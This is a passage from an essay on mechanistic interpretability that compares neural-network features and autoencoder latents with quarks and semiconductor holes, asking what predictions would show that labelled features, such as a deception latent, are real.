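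| | Quarks | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Where they occur | Every proton has the same kinds. | Each network learns its own, though copies of one network share them. |
| Fixed properties | Each kind has one charge and one spin. | Nobody has found an equivalent. |
| Conservation | Total charge never changes. | No known quantity has to balance. |
| Effect of the method | Different experiments give the same charges. | Changing an autoencoder's size or random start changes many latents. |
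| Intervention | Nobody can pick out one quark and change it. | Researchers can change any activation exactly and repeat the experiment. |
| Theory | QCD covers all hadrons. | Theories cover a few special cases. |

The first difference matters because physicists can combine measurements from billions of protons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe the "universality hypothesis" that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If it is false, they say, attempts to understand language models are practically doomed, because each network could solve the same task in its own way.

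That is too pessimistic. A company can run millions of identical copies of one model, so its features are worth understanding even if the next model lacks them. The differences between networks may also follow a pattern. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied networks trained on several mathematical operations and could describe the whole family of features they might learn, but which of these a particular network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. A theory of features might likewise be able to predict only which features a network could learn.

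Physicists could use conservation laws to discover that something was missing. The proton's missing momentum, for instance, pointed to gluons. An autoencoder also leaves something out, but no similar law limits what the missing part can be. It could be faint features, a curve that single latents fit badly, or noise. The word "feature" is also less definite than "quark". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that researchers use "feature" for individual neurons, directions, an autoencoder's latents and the nodes of a circuit. Physicists disagreed about quarks too, but each proposal gave quarks definite charges, fractional for Gell-Mann and Zweig and whole-number for Han and Nambu, so experiments could help decide between the proposals.

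Choices of method affect measurements of quarks as well as features. The number of quarks and gluons detected in a proton by scattering electrons depends on Q², which the experimenter chooses. But QCD has equations that convert a measurement at one value of Q² into a prediction for another, while nobody has equations that turn the latents of a small autoencoder into those of a large one. The theory of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg is a step towards this, since it predicts that the most common features should survive.

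Interpretability researchers can intervene on networks in ways that physicists never could with quarks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can change a network at any point, as precisely as they like, and reproduce every experiment perfectly. One could reasonably argue that such good experiments make a theory less necessary, since researchers who can check directly what a feature does may not need the indirect kind of support that QCD gave quarks.

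This works for a question about one model and one set of prompts, but it does not predict what the model will do on untested prompts, and there are too many to test them all. The trigonometry of modular addition covers all 12,769 pairs because it explains why the method works. Results from steering experiments with a deception feature apply to the conversations in the experiment and perhaps others like them.

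### Was Zweig in the same position?

The best reply to these objections is that quarks also had no accepted theory between 1964 and 1973. Nobody could explain why quarks never came out of hadrons, and three identical quarks seemed to break a basic law of physics. A critic who demanded a theory first would have wrongly told Zweig to give up. Features may now be at the stage quarks had reached in 1965.

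The comparison is only partly fair, because the quark model of 1965 already had definite consequences beyond the data it was based on. With the same few ingredients, it explained the families of hadrons, Zweig's missing phi decay and the ratio of the proton's magnetism to the neutron's. It also suggested that pions, which have one quark and one antiquark, should collide with protons about two-thirds as often as other protons do, since a proton has three quarks. At high energies the measured ratio is a little over 0.6.

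The model also ruled out ordinary mesons with a charge of 2, because the largest charge a quark and an antiquark can have together is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. Finding one would have refuted this prediction. Experimenters found no meson with a charge of 2 until 2022, when one appeared at the Large Hadron Collider. It seems to contain two quarks and two antiquarks, rather than the one of each in an ordinary meson.

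Most labelled latents don't rule out anything so clearly. If a deception latent is inactive during a lie, the label may have been slightly wrong, another latent may have been active instead, or the model may not have represented the statement as a lie. Any of these explanations could be true, but unless researchers say beforehand which result would count against the feature, its successes are weaker evidence. The waves in modular addition meet this standard, and the planned rhymes come fairly close, because the researchers could have changed "rabbit" and found that the line stayed the same.

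We also remember Zweig because he turned out to be right. In 1956 Shoichi Sakata had proposed that all hadrons were built from the proton, the neutron and a third particle called the lambda. Like Zweig's model, his had three ingredients, and it got the families of mesons right but failed for the baryons. Neither model had a complete theory behind it before QCD, but more of the quark model's separate predictions succeeded. Zweig's example is therefore a good reason to work on features and to take particular ones seriously when they predict something new, but not to believe in a whole catalogue of latents.

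### Are quasi-particles a better comparison?

Features are more like the holes in a semiconductor than like quarks. Like a hole, a feature is usually a collective pattern, spread across many neurons, and people can use it to control the system it belongs to. No one expects holes to be the same in every substance, so it should not trouble us that different networks have different features.

Quasi-particles also suggest how a feature could be real only within limits. A hole behaves like a particle while disturbances in the crystal are fairly small, but this description fails when the crystal is melting. Similarly, a feature might describe a network well on ordinary text but fail when someone steers the network too strongly or when many features interfere with each other.

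But theories of quasi-particles also have to make predictions. Physicists can calculate how holes will move in silicon from the arrangement of its atoms, and two pure samples of silicon have the same kinds of hole. By contrast, two networks with the same design and training data can learn different frequencies for modular addition because their weights started from different random values. The theory of the months is closer to what physicists have, because researchers can use it to calculate a pattern from the material that produced it. To do the same for deception, they would have to work out from a model's training what pattern to expect, and then find it in a model they had not yet examined.
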